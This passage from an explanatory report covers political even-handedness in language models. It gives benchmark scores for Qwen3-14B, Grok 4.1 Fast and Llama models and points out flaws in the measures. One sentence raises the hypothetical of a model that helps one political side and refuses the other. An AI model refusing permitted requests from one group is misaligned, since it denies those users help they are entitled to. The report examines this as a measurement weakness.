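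The training raised Qwen3-14B's score for even-handed tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, so the figures don't show whether people on each side would consider the treatment equal. The helpfulness score, which Phan and colleagues call Helpfulness Consistency, is also an average over single answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same 50% as one that gave both sides half the help.

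A model can do well on both measures without presenting the two views together, by arguing well for the tax when asked to and just as well against it when asked for that instead. Users on each side then get equally good answers, but someone who makes only one of the requests sees only one side's arguments.

### What developers disclose

It is unclear whether any major developer trains a deployed chatbot on group-specific reward models. The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, MPO and APPA described earlier used open research models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The closest system in public use is probably X's Community Writer, but it writes notes for human raters and doesn't answer users directly.

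In an announcement quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Meta said Llama 4 should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. The quoted passage doesn't include a training method. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gives strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3. On OvertonBench, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.38 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.40, a difference well within the margin of error, so the reported fall in slant didn't come with a measurable gain in the number of viewpoints represented.
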